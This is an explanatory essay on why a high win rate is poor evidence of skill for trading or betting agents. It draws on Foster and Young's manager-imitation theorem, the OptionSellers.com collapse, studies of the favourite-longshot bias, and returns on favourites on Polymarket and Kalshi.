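Lo's fund depended on the market prices of the 1990s. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves a general result that does not require the insurance to be overpriced. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), explains the method through an invented manager called Oz.

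Oz has no investing skill, but he raises $100 million for a five-year fund. He promises to beat Treasury bills, which yield 4%, by at least 10 percentage points a year. Every year he charges 2% of the fund plus 20% of any return above the Treasury bill rate.

At the start of the year, Oz sells contracts that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The fair price is $100,000 each. He keeps enough money in Treasury bills to pay every buyer, so if he sells c contracts, he needs c million dollars. He has his original $100 million plus the proceeds of the sales, which gives

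c = 100 + 0.1c, so c ≈ 111.

There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen and Oz owes nothing. In that case, his $111.1 million earns 4% interest and becomes $115.5 million, a return of 15.5% on the original $100 million. There is a 10% chance that he has to pay out $111 million, which leaves the investors with about $4.5 million. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is close to what Treasury bills alone would have earned. But the fund has a 59% chance of lasting all five years without a crash, and Oz can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees.

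The same method can produce any record of excess returns. Let x be the factor by which the manager wants to beat the benchmark in one period, so that x is 1.1 for an excess return of 10%. If the fund starts the period with w dollars, the manager sells xw contracts. Each pays a dollar with probability 1 − 1/x, and all depend on the same event. The starting money and the proceeds exactly cover the possible payout:

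w + xw(1 − 1/x) = xw.

With probability 1/x, the event does not happen and the fund grows to xw; otherwise the fund has nothing. The fund's average value is w, so the manager has added no value. Over T periods, the manager achieves the series of excess returns x₁, x₂, …, x_T with probability 1/(x₁x₂…x_T). For x = 1.1, the chance of success in one period is 91%, the same as for the agent that buys at 50 cents and sells at 55.

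Foster and Young calculated how often the imitation would go undetected:

| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports would not reveal the risk of a large loss. A manager who imitates an excess return of 3% a year can divide it into 365 tiny daily gains. The manager still has a 74% chance of lasting ten years without the large loss, and the record would then show a gain on all 3,650 days.

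The theorem also applies to fees, under any contract that never makes the manager pay a penalty. Suppose a skilled manager reliably beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years and earns total fees of M. An unskilled manager who copies that record collects the same fees 74% of the time, so the expected fees are at least 0.74M. The skilled manager's investors end up with 1.34 times as much money, so the unskilled manager's fees are at least as high as a share of the fund's expected final value.

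Penalties do not separate the skilled manager from the unskilled one either. In an example from *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2016), the skilled manager always earns 5%, while the unskilled manager earns 5% with probability 1/1.05 and otherwise loses everything. Each must put up a deposit and forfeits it after a loss. The unskilled manager has a 1 in 21 chance of losing the deposit. The skilled manager will never lose it, but gives up the 5% that the money could have earned elsewhere. For both managers, the expected cost of the deposit equals the expected fee at the same deposit size. If the fee is 2% of the fund's final value, for example, a deposit of 42% of the money under management drives both managers away, and any smaller deposit attracts both.

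*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no compensation scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their past returns. Evaluators who can also see a manager's positions and strategy have more evidence, and some measures of performance, unlike pay schemes, are immune to this kind of manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported that secrecy, borrowed money and derivatives make hedge funds especially vulnerable to it. The owner of a betting agent can usually see every trade, so secrecy is less of a problem.

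Lagziel and Lehrer also found a scheme that avoids this result. Managers compete with each other, and the deposits of those who do badly go to those who do well. This compensates skilled managers for tying up their money, so a suitable deposit deters only the unskilled. The scheme works if no manager can more than double the money in a single period. They prove that without that limit, separating skilled managers from unskilled ones is impossible. A cheap longshot can pay many times its price, so an evaluator of betting agents would have to limit how much of its bankroll each agent could put on one.

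A long record of high returns can still be strong evidence of skill, because an unskilled manager has only a 3% chance of imitating an excess return of 20% a year for 20 years. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) turns this idea into a statistical test. Alpha is the return that a fund earns beyond what its exposure to the market explains. The test relies on Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. A fund therefore passes at the 5% level only if it has grown at least twenty-fold after adjusting for the market.

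They tried the test on an invented fund that held the S&P 500 and added 2% every six months by selling options. Each sale had about a 2% chance of bankrupting the fund. A standard test gave the fund a t-statistic of 17.05, which implies less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that its success was luck. Their own test put that chance at 14%, too high to persuade a careful statistician. For the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, the standard test gave 0.005% and theirs gave 1.3%.

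The 74 straight wins that contract F needed come from the same bound, because an agent that puts its whole bankroll on contracts at 96 cents multiplies its money twenty-fold after 74 wins. A test this strict will also miss a lot of real skill, since a manager who beat the market by 3% a year would need 101 years to build a twenty-fold lead over it. Foster and colleagues shorten the wait by testing what the fund would have earned with borrowed money and insurance against total loss. This version cuts the figure for Berkshire to about 0.1%.

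### The collapse of OptionSellers.com

OptionSellers.com was a Florida firm that sold options on commodities for wealthy clients, who had to invest at least $250,000. Its founder, James Cordier, had co-written *The Complete Guide to Option Selling*. On 15 November 2018 the firm told its 290 clients that they had lost all their money and would probably owe more, according to Early Retirement Now's *The OptionSellers.com debacle* (2018).

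The losses came from a sudden move in natural gas prices, which Cordier blamed on a "rogue wave" in a video apology. ThinkAdvisor's *Wiped Out Hedge Fund Manager Confesses Losses on YouTube* (2018) cites an estimate that clients lost about $150 million. A lawyer quoted in BloombergQuint's *Founder of Stricken Hedge Fund Promoted Naked Option Selling* said that some accounts held "naked" options, meaning the seller owned nothing to offset a payout.

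Selling naked options exposed clients to losses greater than their investment. The buyer of contract F can lose at most 96 cents, but the seller of a naked call option, which pays out when a price rises, has no limit on losses. The firm's broker closed about 300 accounts and sought another $35.3 million from the clients, as Bloomberg's *Broker Seeks $35 Million From Customers of Wiped-Out Fund Manager* reported. That averages about $118,000 per account.

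A table of win rates from the day before the gas price moved would have given little warning. Options with strikes far from the current price usually expire worthless, and each one that does is a win for the seller. The options that ruined the clients were still open, so the win rate would have excluded them. Valuing the open positions every day would have shown losses as soon as they began, though by then the clients might have had little time to get out.

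Information from outside the record would have been more useful. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Closer Look November's Big Oil Gas Price Moves* explains that many people thought large moves in gas prices were over because American gas was cheap and plentiful. A month before the collapse, however, the centre had warned that unusually low gas stocks created a risk of a winter price spike. People tend to forget warnings that weren't borne out, so it's easy to give one successful warning too much credit. Still, the low stocks were a reason to doubt that the calm would last, and a list of past wins could not have included that information.

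OptionSellers.com is well known because it failed, so its case shows that the danger is real but not how common it is. Finding out how often option sellers fail, or whether they lose money on average, would require the results of all of them, including those still trading and those that closed quietly. Hedge fund databases have the opposite bias. Lo points out that few of them keep the histories of funds that have shut down, which makes the industry look safer than it is.

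### When selling insurance is a good bet

Insurers can reply that rare large losses are a normal part of their business. A homeowner will pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire, and the difference rewards the insurer for taking the risk. Lo makes a similar point about catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against disasters. These reinsurers know what they could lose and how likely it is, and they keep enough capital to pay.

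Early Retirement Now's *The strategy in a nutshell*, whose author sells options himself, defends the practice. It argues that options are usually overpriced because the market movement implied by their price, called implied volatility, is normally greater than the movement that follows. It also argues that selling options every day gives about 250 independent trades a year, so the occasional large losses average out. It concedes that averaging helps only if the expected return is positive. Averaging also depends on the trades being independent, which is doubtful if they are all on the same market and a crisis lasts more than a day.

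A small change to contract F shows why both sides can cite the same record. If the contract still wins 95% of the time but costs 93 cents instead of 96, the buyer gains an average of 2 cents per contract. The chance of winning the first 20 bets is still 36%. One loss cancels about 13 wins instead of 24, but the record will still usually consist of many small gains and a few much larger losses. By the earlier calculation, an evaluator would need about 910 independent bets to show that this contract is profitable.

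A long run of small wins does not prove that an agent is reckless or unskilled. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* describes strategies whose gains are offset by very rare and large losses as especially suitable for disguising luck as skill, but an honest insurer's results can look much the same. Collective2, a marketplace for trading strategies, deals with this by warning investors that "premium collecting" strategies as a category are typically profitable trade by trade but may have "infrequent, but extremely large, losses".

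An investor can learn from a label of this kind what sort of loss to expect, but not whether the price is high enough to cover it. For heavy favourites, that depends on whether they typically cost more than their chance of winning, like F, or less, like the contract at 93 cents. One agent's record rarely contains enough bets to settle this, but the combined prices and results of thousands of races, matches and markets can settle it.

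## What bettors on favourites have earned at racetracks and bookmakers

Bets on heavy favourites at racetracks and bookmakers usually cost more than they are worth, as contract F does, but bets on longshots are usually much worse value. An agent that always backs favourites therefore wins often and loses money more slowly than one that bets at random. Its results seem respectable next to those of most other bettors, which makes win rate look like a better target than it is.

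### Returns at short and long odds

The first evidence came from American racetracks. Griffith (1949), in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, grouped the horses in 1,386 races by their odds and counted the winners in each group. If the odds match the horses' chances, the number of winners multiplied by the odds should equal the number of horses, so a hundred horses at odds of 5 should include 20 winners. The product fell short in every group, so a bettor would have lost money at any odds. After Griffith adjusted for the tracks' average take of 13%, favourites won more often than their odds implied and longshots less often. The pattern switched at odds of 6.1, a probability of about 16%. In races from August 1934, when he assumed bettors were much poorer, it switched at 18%.

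Ali (2008), in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors*, first published in 1977, found the same pattern in 20,247 harness races, where the horses pull a light cart. The largest study, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, found it in data on all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001, as well as 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones. The bias does not depend on one way of setting prices, because it appears in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds, in the United States, where the odds come from a betting pool, and in Australia, which has both systems.

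Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, collected data on 238,297 starts at 30 American tracks between 2016 and 2018. Jullien and Salanié (2005), in *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors*, report returns on bets with bookmakers from 34,443 British races. Hegarty and Whelan studied bookmakers' margins using data from more than 140,000 soccer and tennis matches.

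| Bets | Loss on favourites | Loss on longshots | Loss on all bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US racing, 1992–2001 (Snowberg and Wolfers) | 5.5% (the favourite in every race) | 61% (odds of 101 or longer) | 23% |
| US racing, 2016–2018 (Green and colleagues) | 15% (odds of 2) | 37% (odds of 31) | – |
| British racing, 1986–1995 (Jullien and Salanié) | under 10% (odds of 2) | 25% (odds of 11) | – |
| European soccer, 2011–2022 (Hegarty and Whelan) | 2% (likeliest tenth of bets) | 17% (least likely tenth) | 7.8% |
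| Professional tennis, 2011–2022 (Hegarty and Whelan) | 3% (likeliest tenth of bets) | 23% (least likely tenth) | about 7.5% |

The 5.5% loss in the first row looks too small. Green and colleagues put the loss at odds of 2 in that study at about 15%, the same as in their own data, and Snowberg and Wolfers report losses of about 18% at odds between 5 and 10. Favourites as a group could lose only 5.5% if many had odds well below 2 and nearly broke even. For a horse at even odds, a loss of about 15% is the safer estimate.

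Richard Thaler and William Ziemba suggested in 1988 that bets on the most extreme favourites were profitable. If so, those bets would resemble the version of contract F that costs 93 cents. But Snowberg and Wolfers found no such profit in any of their data sets, and concluded that no simple betting rule made money.

### Working through a bet at even odds

A bet on a horse at odds of 2 is equivalent to a contract at 50 cents, so its break-even win rate is 50%. A return of 85 cents per dollar means these horses win only 42.5% of the time. The tracks in Green and colleagues' data took an average of 17 cents per dollar, so without any bias every bet would have returned 83 cents, and horses at odds of 2 would have won 41.5% of the time. The bias therefore gives people who back these horses 2 of the 17 cents that the tracks take from each dollar.

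Suppose one agent makes a thousand $1 bets on horses at odds of 2, and another makes a thousand at odds of 31, where each bet returns 63 cents on average. The first agent can expect about 425 wins and a loss of $150, and the second about 20 wins and a loss of $370. Win rate and profit rank these two agents in the same order, so comparing only them wouldn't reveal the problem with win rate. The problem appears when the evaluator includes an agent that doesn't bet, which loses nothing but has no win rate.

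The comparison also depends on both agents staking the same amount of money. If they instead bought the same number of contracts, the first would pay 50 cents for a contract worth 42.5 cents and lose 7.5 cents on each. The second would pay 3.2 cents for a contract worth 2 cents and lose only 1.2 cents. An agent that bets on favourites can therefore lose more money in total than one that bets on longshots, despite its better return per dollar, if it spends far more on each bet.

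Bookmakers' margins are smaller than the take at racetracks, so bets on favourites come closer to breaking even. In Hegarty and Whelan's soccer data, the odds implied an average loss of 6.5%, but the tenth of bets most likely to win lost 2%. The bias made up for about two-thirds of the margin. A loss this small is hard to detect in one agent's record. For a favourite priced at 80 cents, a 2% loss means winning 78.4% of the time instead of 80%. An evaluator would need about 3,900 bets to detect that difference, using the same test that required 2,600 bets for contract F.

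Some bettors pay less than the full take because American tracks give rebates to people who bet large sums. A bettor who got back more than 15 cents per dollar bet would make a profit at odds of 2. Green and colleagues could not see the rebates, but they found that money bet just before a race goes disproportionately to favourites, and press reports attribute much of this late betting to professionals. An agent without a rebate should not expect to make the same profits.

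### Why favourites are the better buy

An owner who hopes the bias will help an agent in a new market needs some idea of what causes it. Two of the oldest explanations are that bettors overestimate small probabilities, and that they judge the probabilities correctly but enjoy taking risks.

Ordinary bets on the winner cannot separate these explanations. Horses at odds of 31 win about 2% of the time. Bettors may accept those odds because they treat the 2% chance as if it were 3.2%, which would make the odds fair, or because they know the chance is 2% but value a $31 payout as much as a risk-neutral bettor would value $49. In general, if p is the true probability and D the odds, the first explanation requires a perceived probability of 1/D, and the second requires a win at odds D to be worth 1/p to the bettor. Both can fit any pattern of returns because each can use a different value at every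 level of odds.

Snowberg and Wolfers separated them by using bets on more than one horse. An exacta is a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. Two horses at odds of 5 and 10 have implied chances of winning of 20% and 10%. If the horse at 5 wins, and the remaining horses keep the same relative chances in the race for second place, the horse at 10 has a 0.10/(1 − 0.20), or 12.5%, chance of finishing second, which corresponds to odds of 8. If bettors judge the two stages separately, with the same errors they make in ordinary bets, the exacta should have odds of 5 × 8 = 40. For the opposite order, the odds should be 10 × 4.5 = 45. The average odds in the data were 40 and 45.

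If bettors enjoy unlikely wins, they should accept a worse price for them, so both exactas should have shorter odds. The misjudgement model came closer to the actual price for 58% of 197,551 exactas, 54% of quinellas (bets on the first two horses in either order) and 71% of trifectas (bets on the first three in order). The results were similar when Snowberg and Wolfers estimated the chances of finishing second directly from past races.

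The advantage is modest except for trifectas, and the test can distinguish the two explanations only if bettors judge each stage of a combined bet separately. If they misjudge the probability of the whole combination, the misjudgement model makes the same predictions as a taste for risk. So the evidence favours a particular kind of misjudgement, in which bettors consider the stages one at a time.

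*What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?* (Moskowitz and Vasudevan, 2020) compares two kinds of bet on the same game, using data from 36,609 American football and basketball games. A moneyline bet pays if the chosen team wins. A spread bet on the favourite pays only if the team wins by more than a margin set by the bookmaker, which makes each side of the bet about equally likely to win. Moneyline bets showed the usual bias, but spread bets did not. If the market overestimated weak teams, both kinds of bet should have been biased. Moskowitz and Vasudevan therefore argue that the bias arises mainly because bettors like payoffs that resemble a lottery.

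Their comparison shows that the market does not misjudge how strong the teams are. It is weaker evidence about small probabilities, since bettors could know that a team is likely to lose by 20 points and still overestimate its chance of winning. The two studies also disagree less than they seem to, because both favour a version of prospect theory, a psychological account in which people give small probabilities too much weight. Snowberg and Wolfers treat that weight as a mistake but acknowledge that it could instead be a preference for particular gambles, and prices do not distinguish between the two explanations.

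The bias can also arise when bettors are right on average but disagree, an idea that goes back to Ali's 1977 paper. Suppose a pool has two horses, no take and equal stakes. The favourite's true chance is 80%, and bettors' beliefs about it are spread evenly between 70% and 90%. The pool balances with the favourite priced at 75 cents, because 75% of bettors believe its chance is higher than 75%. A price of 80 cents would require 80% of the money to be on the favourite, but only half the bettors believe its chance is higher than 80%. The favourite is therefore 5 cents too cheap and the longshot 5 cents too expensive. On an exchange where the price settles at the median belief, the same bettors would produce a price of 80 cents and no bias.

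For this reason, *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) calls a horse's share of the pool its "market probability" rather than treating it as a belief that all bettors hold. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) adds that bettors may have private information. If many of them independently back the same horse, the final odds reveal this good news about its chances only after betting has closed. The favourite's final share of the pool therefore understates its chance of winning.

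Whelan (2023) argues in *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* that the favourite-longshot bias needs a different explanation at bookmakers than in betting pools. In a pool, extra money on longshots automatically shortens their odds. But if one bookmaker offered poor odds on longshots because bettors would accept them, a competitor could offer slightly better odds and take the business. As long as bookmakers care only about their average profit, this competition would prevent bettors' misjudged probabilities or taste for risk from affecting the odds.

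Whelan's alternative combines disagreement among bettors with caution among bookmakers. Suppose again that a favourite has an 80% chance of winning and beliefs range evenly from 70% to 90%. With a margin of 5%, a bettor backs the favourite only if they think its chance is above 84.2%, and the longshot only if they think the favourite's chance is below 78.9%. About 29% of potential bettors choose the favourite, 44% choose the longshot and the rest stay out. The bookmaker therefore takes more bets on the longshot, where its profits vary most. A cautious bookmaker will offer worse odds on longshots to compensate for this risk.

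This explanation also fits the spread bets. When both sides have an even chance, the margin discourages the same number of people from betting on each, so a cautious bookmaker has no reason to offer one side worse odds. Moskowitz and Vasudevan doubt that disagreement is the main cause, because extreme underdogs attract a larger share of bets than moderate ones. But Whelan's model also predicts that the longshot's share of bets will grow as the favourite gets stronger. The model can reproduce the pattern of returns in tennis, but this does not show that bookmakers are as cautious as it assumes. The comparison of moneyline and spread bets is evidence against the idea that the market misjudges teams, but it does not show whether bettors' tastes or bookmakers' caution explains the returns.

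The size of the bias varies between racetracks. Green and colleagues found that someone betting at random would lose about the normal take at some tracks and up to twice as much at others. A general preference for longshots would explain this only if bettors differed between tracks. Green and colleagues suggest that the tracks mislead inexperienced bettors through the morning line, a forecast of the odds that each track publishes before betting opens. Horses with forecast odds of 31 won only 1.1% of their races, although the forecast implied a chance of about 3%. Tracks with accurate forecasts had no bias in their final odds.

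The people who write these forecasts are supposed to predict the betting, so biased betting could also cause biased forecasts. But horses with a forecast of 31 typically started at odds longer than 51, so the betting corrected part of the forecasts' error. This makes it more plausible that the forecasts influence inexperienced bettors and that professionals then reduce the bias without removing it.

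### Where the bias disappears or reverses

Studies of racing in Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand have found no favourite–longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers cite two of them, which cover 5,343 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan. Green and colleagues point out that tracks in all three countries publish ratings of the horses instead of forecast odds, which is consistent with their explanation of the bias. But the three countries can also differ in many other ways from those where the bias appears.

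In American team sports, some studies have found the reverse, with favourites returning less than longshots. Green and colleagues cite several, including Woodland and Woodland's 1994 study of baseball. But Moskowitz and Vasudevan found the usual bias in football and basketball moneyline bets, so Green and colleagues' description of the reversal as generally true of these sports is too broad. An evaluator cannot assume that a pattern in one sport will hold in another, even within one country.

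In markets with no favourite-longshot bias, an agent that backs favourites loses the same share of its stakes as one that bets at random, and it loses a larger share where the bias is reversed.

Suppose an agent buys favourites at 80 cents in two markets. They win 78% of the time in the first, which has the usual bias, and 76% of the time in the second, which has a reverse bias. The agent loses 2.5% of its stakes in the first market and 5% in the second. Its losses are twice as large in the second market, but its win rate is only two percentage points lower and still looks high.

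### What prices reveal about an agent

With enough races, a researcher can use betting data to estimate what a policy would have earned, such as backing every horse at odds of 2, whatever the bettors were thinking. The estimate needs some care at a track with a pool, because the odds can change after the agent bets. Horses with morning-line odds of 2 start at 1.5 on average, according to Green and colleagues. An agent that expected to double its money would then gain only 50 cents on the dollar if the horse won.

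The average return for a band of odds is also a poor guide to how an agent that chooses well within that band would do. If an agent could pick out horses at odds of 2 that win 55% of the time, it would make 10% on its stakes while the average bettor at those odds lost 15%. Finding out whether an agent has that skill would require examining its own bets.

An agent that backs favourites may be trying to raise its win rate, or it may have noticed that favourites lose less per dollar and be trying to limit its losses. Prices cannot show which, because the purchases would look the same. Jullien and Salanié describe a similar problem with human bettors. Racing data rarely include individual bets, so researchers usually cannot see how much each person staked or separate a liking for risk from the enjoyment of a day at the races. Instead, they infer the preferences of an imaginary average bettor,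 whom the economist Martin Weitzman called "Mr. Avmart" in a 1965 study of 12,000 New York races.

Several early studies found that bettors avoided favourites more than usual in the last race of the day, but their samples were small, and Snowberg and Wolfers found no statistically significant difference between the last race and the others in their much larger data set. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed prospect theory, thought that bettors who were behind wanted a win large enough to recover the day's losses. Such bettors would be judging themselves by whether they finished the day ahead, like the agent that doubles its stake after each loss.

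To find out whether scoring by win rate makes an agent back favourites, a researcher has to change the scoring, keep the prices the same, and see whether the agent's bets change.

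## What buyers of favourites earn on Kalshi and Polymarket

Heavy favourites have been a better buy on Kalshi and Polymarket than at racetracks. Before fees, they have cost slightly less on average than they paid out, so an agent with no skill could have bought them, won nearly all its bets and made a small profit. But the profit is so small that a fee, a slightly worse price or a different choice of markets can turn it into a loss, while the win rate barely changes.

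### Returns on Polymarket

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, covering 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. It compares the price of each purchase with what the contract paid at settlement, so its returns assume that every buyer held to the end, and they leave out fees and the time the buyer had to wait. It counts purchases at 90 cents or more as favourites and those below 10 cents as longshots.

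Polymarket groups related markets into events. For example, the event "Who will win the 2024 presidential election?" contained a separate market for each candidate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated the average return in three ways, giving equal weight to every market, every dollar or every event. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| What gets equal weight | Return on favourites | Return on longshots |
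|---|---|---|
| Each market | +0.28% (0.24 to 0.31) | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) |
| Each dollar | +0.83% (0.60 to 1.07) | −19.3% (−47.0 to +8.3) |
| Each event | +0.39% (0.35 to 0.44) | +4.1% (1.3 to 6.9) |

Favourites made money by all three methods. With each dollar weighted equally, they earned 0.82 cents per contract, a return of 0.83%, which implies an average price of about 98 or 99 cents. These contracts therefore won about 99% of the time, so an agent that bought them at random would have won almost every bet but earned a return of less than 1%.

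In percentage terms, the losses on longshots look much larger than the gains on favourites, mainly because longshots are so cheap. Buyers of longshots lost about $53 million of the $274 million they spent, while buyers of favourites gained about $80 million on $9.7 billion. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, it is overpriced by 2 cents and its buyers lose 40% of their money. The opposite contract costs 95 cents and wins 97% of the time, so it is underpriced by the same 2 cents, but its buyers gain only 2.1%.

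Moderate favourites were more profitable than the heaviest ones. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each market equal weight, contracts bought at 60 to 65 cents won about 7.3 percentage points more often than their prices implied. For contracts above 95 cents, the difference was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. An agent seeking profit would therefore have preferred the cheaper contracts, which won about 70% of the time, while an agent seeking a high win rate would have preferred the more expensive ones, which won about 98% of the time. The advantage at 60 to 65 cents may be hard to exploit, because an average that counts small and large markets equally does not show how much an agent could have bought at those prices.

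Contracts priced between about 4 and 50 cents won less often than their prices implied, so a typical purchase at 30 cents lost money. Contract L is unusual because it costs 30 cents and wins 36% of the time, and an agent needs forecasting skill to find contracts like it.

### Why the weighting changes the result for longshots

The same purchases can show a gain or a loss depending on how their returns are averaged. In an invented example, longshots return 20% in an event with one market and −10% in each of the nine markets of another event. The average return is −7% over the ten markets but +5% over the two events. If bettors spend 95% of their money on the nine-market event, the return per dollar is −8.5%.

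Much the same happened on Polymarket. Longshots did worse in events with many markets, and these events dominate an average over markets. Giving each event equal weight raised the return on longshots from −6.3% to about +4%. Bettors spent the most on longshots in events where longshots did badly, so weighting by dollars lowered the return to −19.3%.

The −19.3% figure is also very uncertain. Its confidence interval includes zero, and it depends heavily on a few events. Without the ten largest events, the loss would be 10.6%. An agent choosing between favourites and longshots can therefore rely more on the small gain on favourites than on any particular estimate of the loss on longshots.

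### How little it takes to remove the gain

A 0.28% return on a 98-cent contract is a profit of 0.27 cents, which means that such contracts win 98.27% of the time instead of 98%. One extra loss in every 370 contracts would remove the profit. An evaluator using the same test that required 2,600 bets for contract F would need about 16,000 independent bets to show that an agent buying these contracts was profitable. At the higher return of 0.83%, the evaluator would still need about 1,600.

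Fees take a large part of a profit this small. Under Polymarket's formula, with a rate of 0.05, a taker pays a fee of 0.10 cents on a contract at 98 cents, which is more than a third of the 0.27-cent profit.

The fee grows as the price falls, and at 95 cents it is 0.24 cents, or 0.25% of the price. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that favourites bought for less than 99 cents returned 0.19% with markets weighted equally, so the fee at 95 cents would more than cancel the average gain. With dollars weighted equally, the same purchases returned 1.7%, which would more than cover the fee. Whether a taker makes money after fees can therefore depend on whether it spreads its money evenly across markets or in proportion to the amounts traded in them.

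The buyer's money is also tied up until settlement. A safe investment that pays 4% a year earns 0.28% in about 25 days and 0.83% in about 76 days. A favourite with the same return earns less than the safe investment if it takes longer to settle. Bürgi and colleagues cite research on the prediction market InTrade by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, who found that favourites were too cheap only when the contracts had well over ten days left to run. Page and Clemen suggested that traders were allowing for the wait.

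Contract F is worse than the average Polymarket favourite. It costs 96 cents and wins 95% of the time, while these returns imply that an average favourite at that price would win 96.3% to 96.8% of the time. The difference is only one or two wins over a hundred bets, so an evaluator who looked at the win rate would have trouble telling an agent that buys average favourites from one that buys contracts like F.

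### Which buyers of favourites did worse

Buyers of favourites gained on average, but some large groups of purchases lost money. In sports markets, buyers lost 0.23% when each market was weighted equally and gained 0.14% when each dollar was, though that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sports attracted 37% of the money spent on Polymarket in the sample, more than any other category. Buyers gained 1.0% by market and 1.4% by dollar in politics, and 0.6% and 0.5% in cryptocurrency. An agent could therefore follow the same policy in sports and politics, with nearly the same win rate, but make money only in politics.

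It also matters whether the agent posts offers or accepts them. With each market weighted equally, buyers of favourites who accepted a posted price (takers) lost 0.46%, while those who posted their own offers (makers) gained 0.64%, a difference of about one cent per contract. With each dollar weighted equally, the difference disappeared: takers gained 0.88% and makers 0.82%. The takers must have spent most of their money in markets where favourites were unusually good value. An agent that spreads small purchases over many markets and always accepts the posted price should expect a return closer to the 0.46% loss, and would also have to pay the fee.

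A posted offer may go unmatched, or someone may accept it because bad news has made it too generous. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe checked for the second problem by tracking prices after makers' purchases. They found no early fall in the prices of favourites, but they could track only contracts that traded again.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured how much accounts that habitually buy favourites earn on those bets. Each month, they calculated what share of its money each active account had spent on favourites over the previous six months. They adjusted this share for the account's trading volume, the number of markets it traded and the categories it preferred. They then took the tenth of accounts with the highest adjusted shares and measured the returns on the favourites these accounts bought in the following month.

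The tenth of accounts with the strongest preference for favourites earned 0.25% on them, while all the others earned 0.88%. The top tenth supplied 15.1% of the money spent on favourites but received only 4.8% of the net gain. The tenth with the weakest preference earned 1.39% on the few favourites they bought. Accounts' preference for favourites was fairly stable. After six months, when the two measurement periods no longer overlapped, 15.8% of the original group was still in the top tenth, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

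An agent could produce this pattern by buying favourites for their high chance of winning without checking the price. It could also do so by buying mostly at 99 cents, where the largest possible return is about 1%, while other accounts bought at 90 cents, where it is 11%. The comparison does not adjust for price differences among favourites, and the account owners' goals are unknown. It does show that a strong preference for favourites was not a sign of skill at buying them.

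Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, used the same trades to study which accounts made money. The top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of the profits, and successful traders tended to post offers while unsuccessful ones accepted them. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* quotes their finding that the bottom 95% of users made 56% of their trades at prices below 10 cents or above 90 cents, compared with 28% for the top 0.1% of earners. These figures combine longshots with favourites, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from buying favourites, and Akey and colleagues advise caution about reading them as evidence of skill.

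### Returns on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues found larger gains on favourites at Kalshi, but mostly for makers. Their data cover 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of trading. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where possible, the price at the same time on each of the previous ten days. They counted both the Yes and No sides of each trade, which gave 313,972 prices.

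Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money after fees. Buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains, which were statistically significant above 70 cents. Before fees, traders as a group break even because they only pay each other, yet the average return on all contracts was about −20%. The average is negative because it gives a 5-cent contract the same weight as a 95-cent one, and the cheap contracts have much larger percentage losses.

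Makers lost an average of 9.6% per contract and takers 31.5%. Part of the gap comes from what they bought, since makers bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at 90 cents or more but only 43.5% of those at 10 cents or less. Makers who paid 50 cents or more gained 2.6% on average. Takers lost money on average even on expensive contracts, though less than on cheap ones.

The makers' 2.6% is the best return for buyers of favourites in any of this research, but individual results had a standard deviation of 33%. By the test used for contract F, an evaluator would need about 1,000 independent bets to show that an agent with this average return was profitable. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that this risk, together with the small sums that could be bet at good prices, may explain why professional investors had not already bid prices up until the gain disappeared.

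The return also dates from a period when makers paid no fee. According to River Markets, makers in 2026 pay 0.16 cents on a 90-cent contract, which would take only about 0.2 percentage points from the return. The bias itself may be shrinking, which could lower the return more.

Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average profit on Yes contracts in each year. With price and profit both in cents and before fees, the lines for the last two years were

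2024: profit = −1.79 + 0.048 × price

2025: profit = −1.85 + 0.021 × price.

For a Yes contract at 96 cents, the line gives a profit before fees of 2.8 cents in 2024 but only 0.2 cents in the first four months of 2025. The taker's fee at that price is 0.27 cents, so a taker would have lost money on average in those four months.

A No contract at 96 cents did better. The 2025 line gives a loss of about 1.8 cents on the opposite side, a Yes contract at 4 cents, so the buyer of No gains about 1.8 cents. A straight line is a rough guide at extreme prices, and the 2025 slope is only weakly significant, so an agent should not treat either number as a forecast. But the numbers suggest that favourites on the No side stayed cheap for longer.

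*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) uses data on 41.6 million Kalshi trades to show that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle as No, and that the firms and individuals who take the other side profit. An agent that buys No in such markets will win often and may also get a good price. If so, its high win rate would accompany a profitable policy, but the profit would come from other traders betting too much on Yes and would end if they stopped.

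### Weather markets in the final hours

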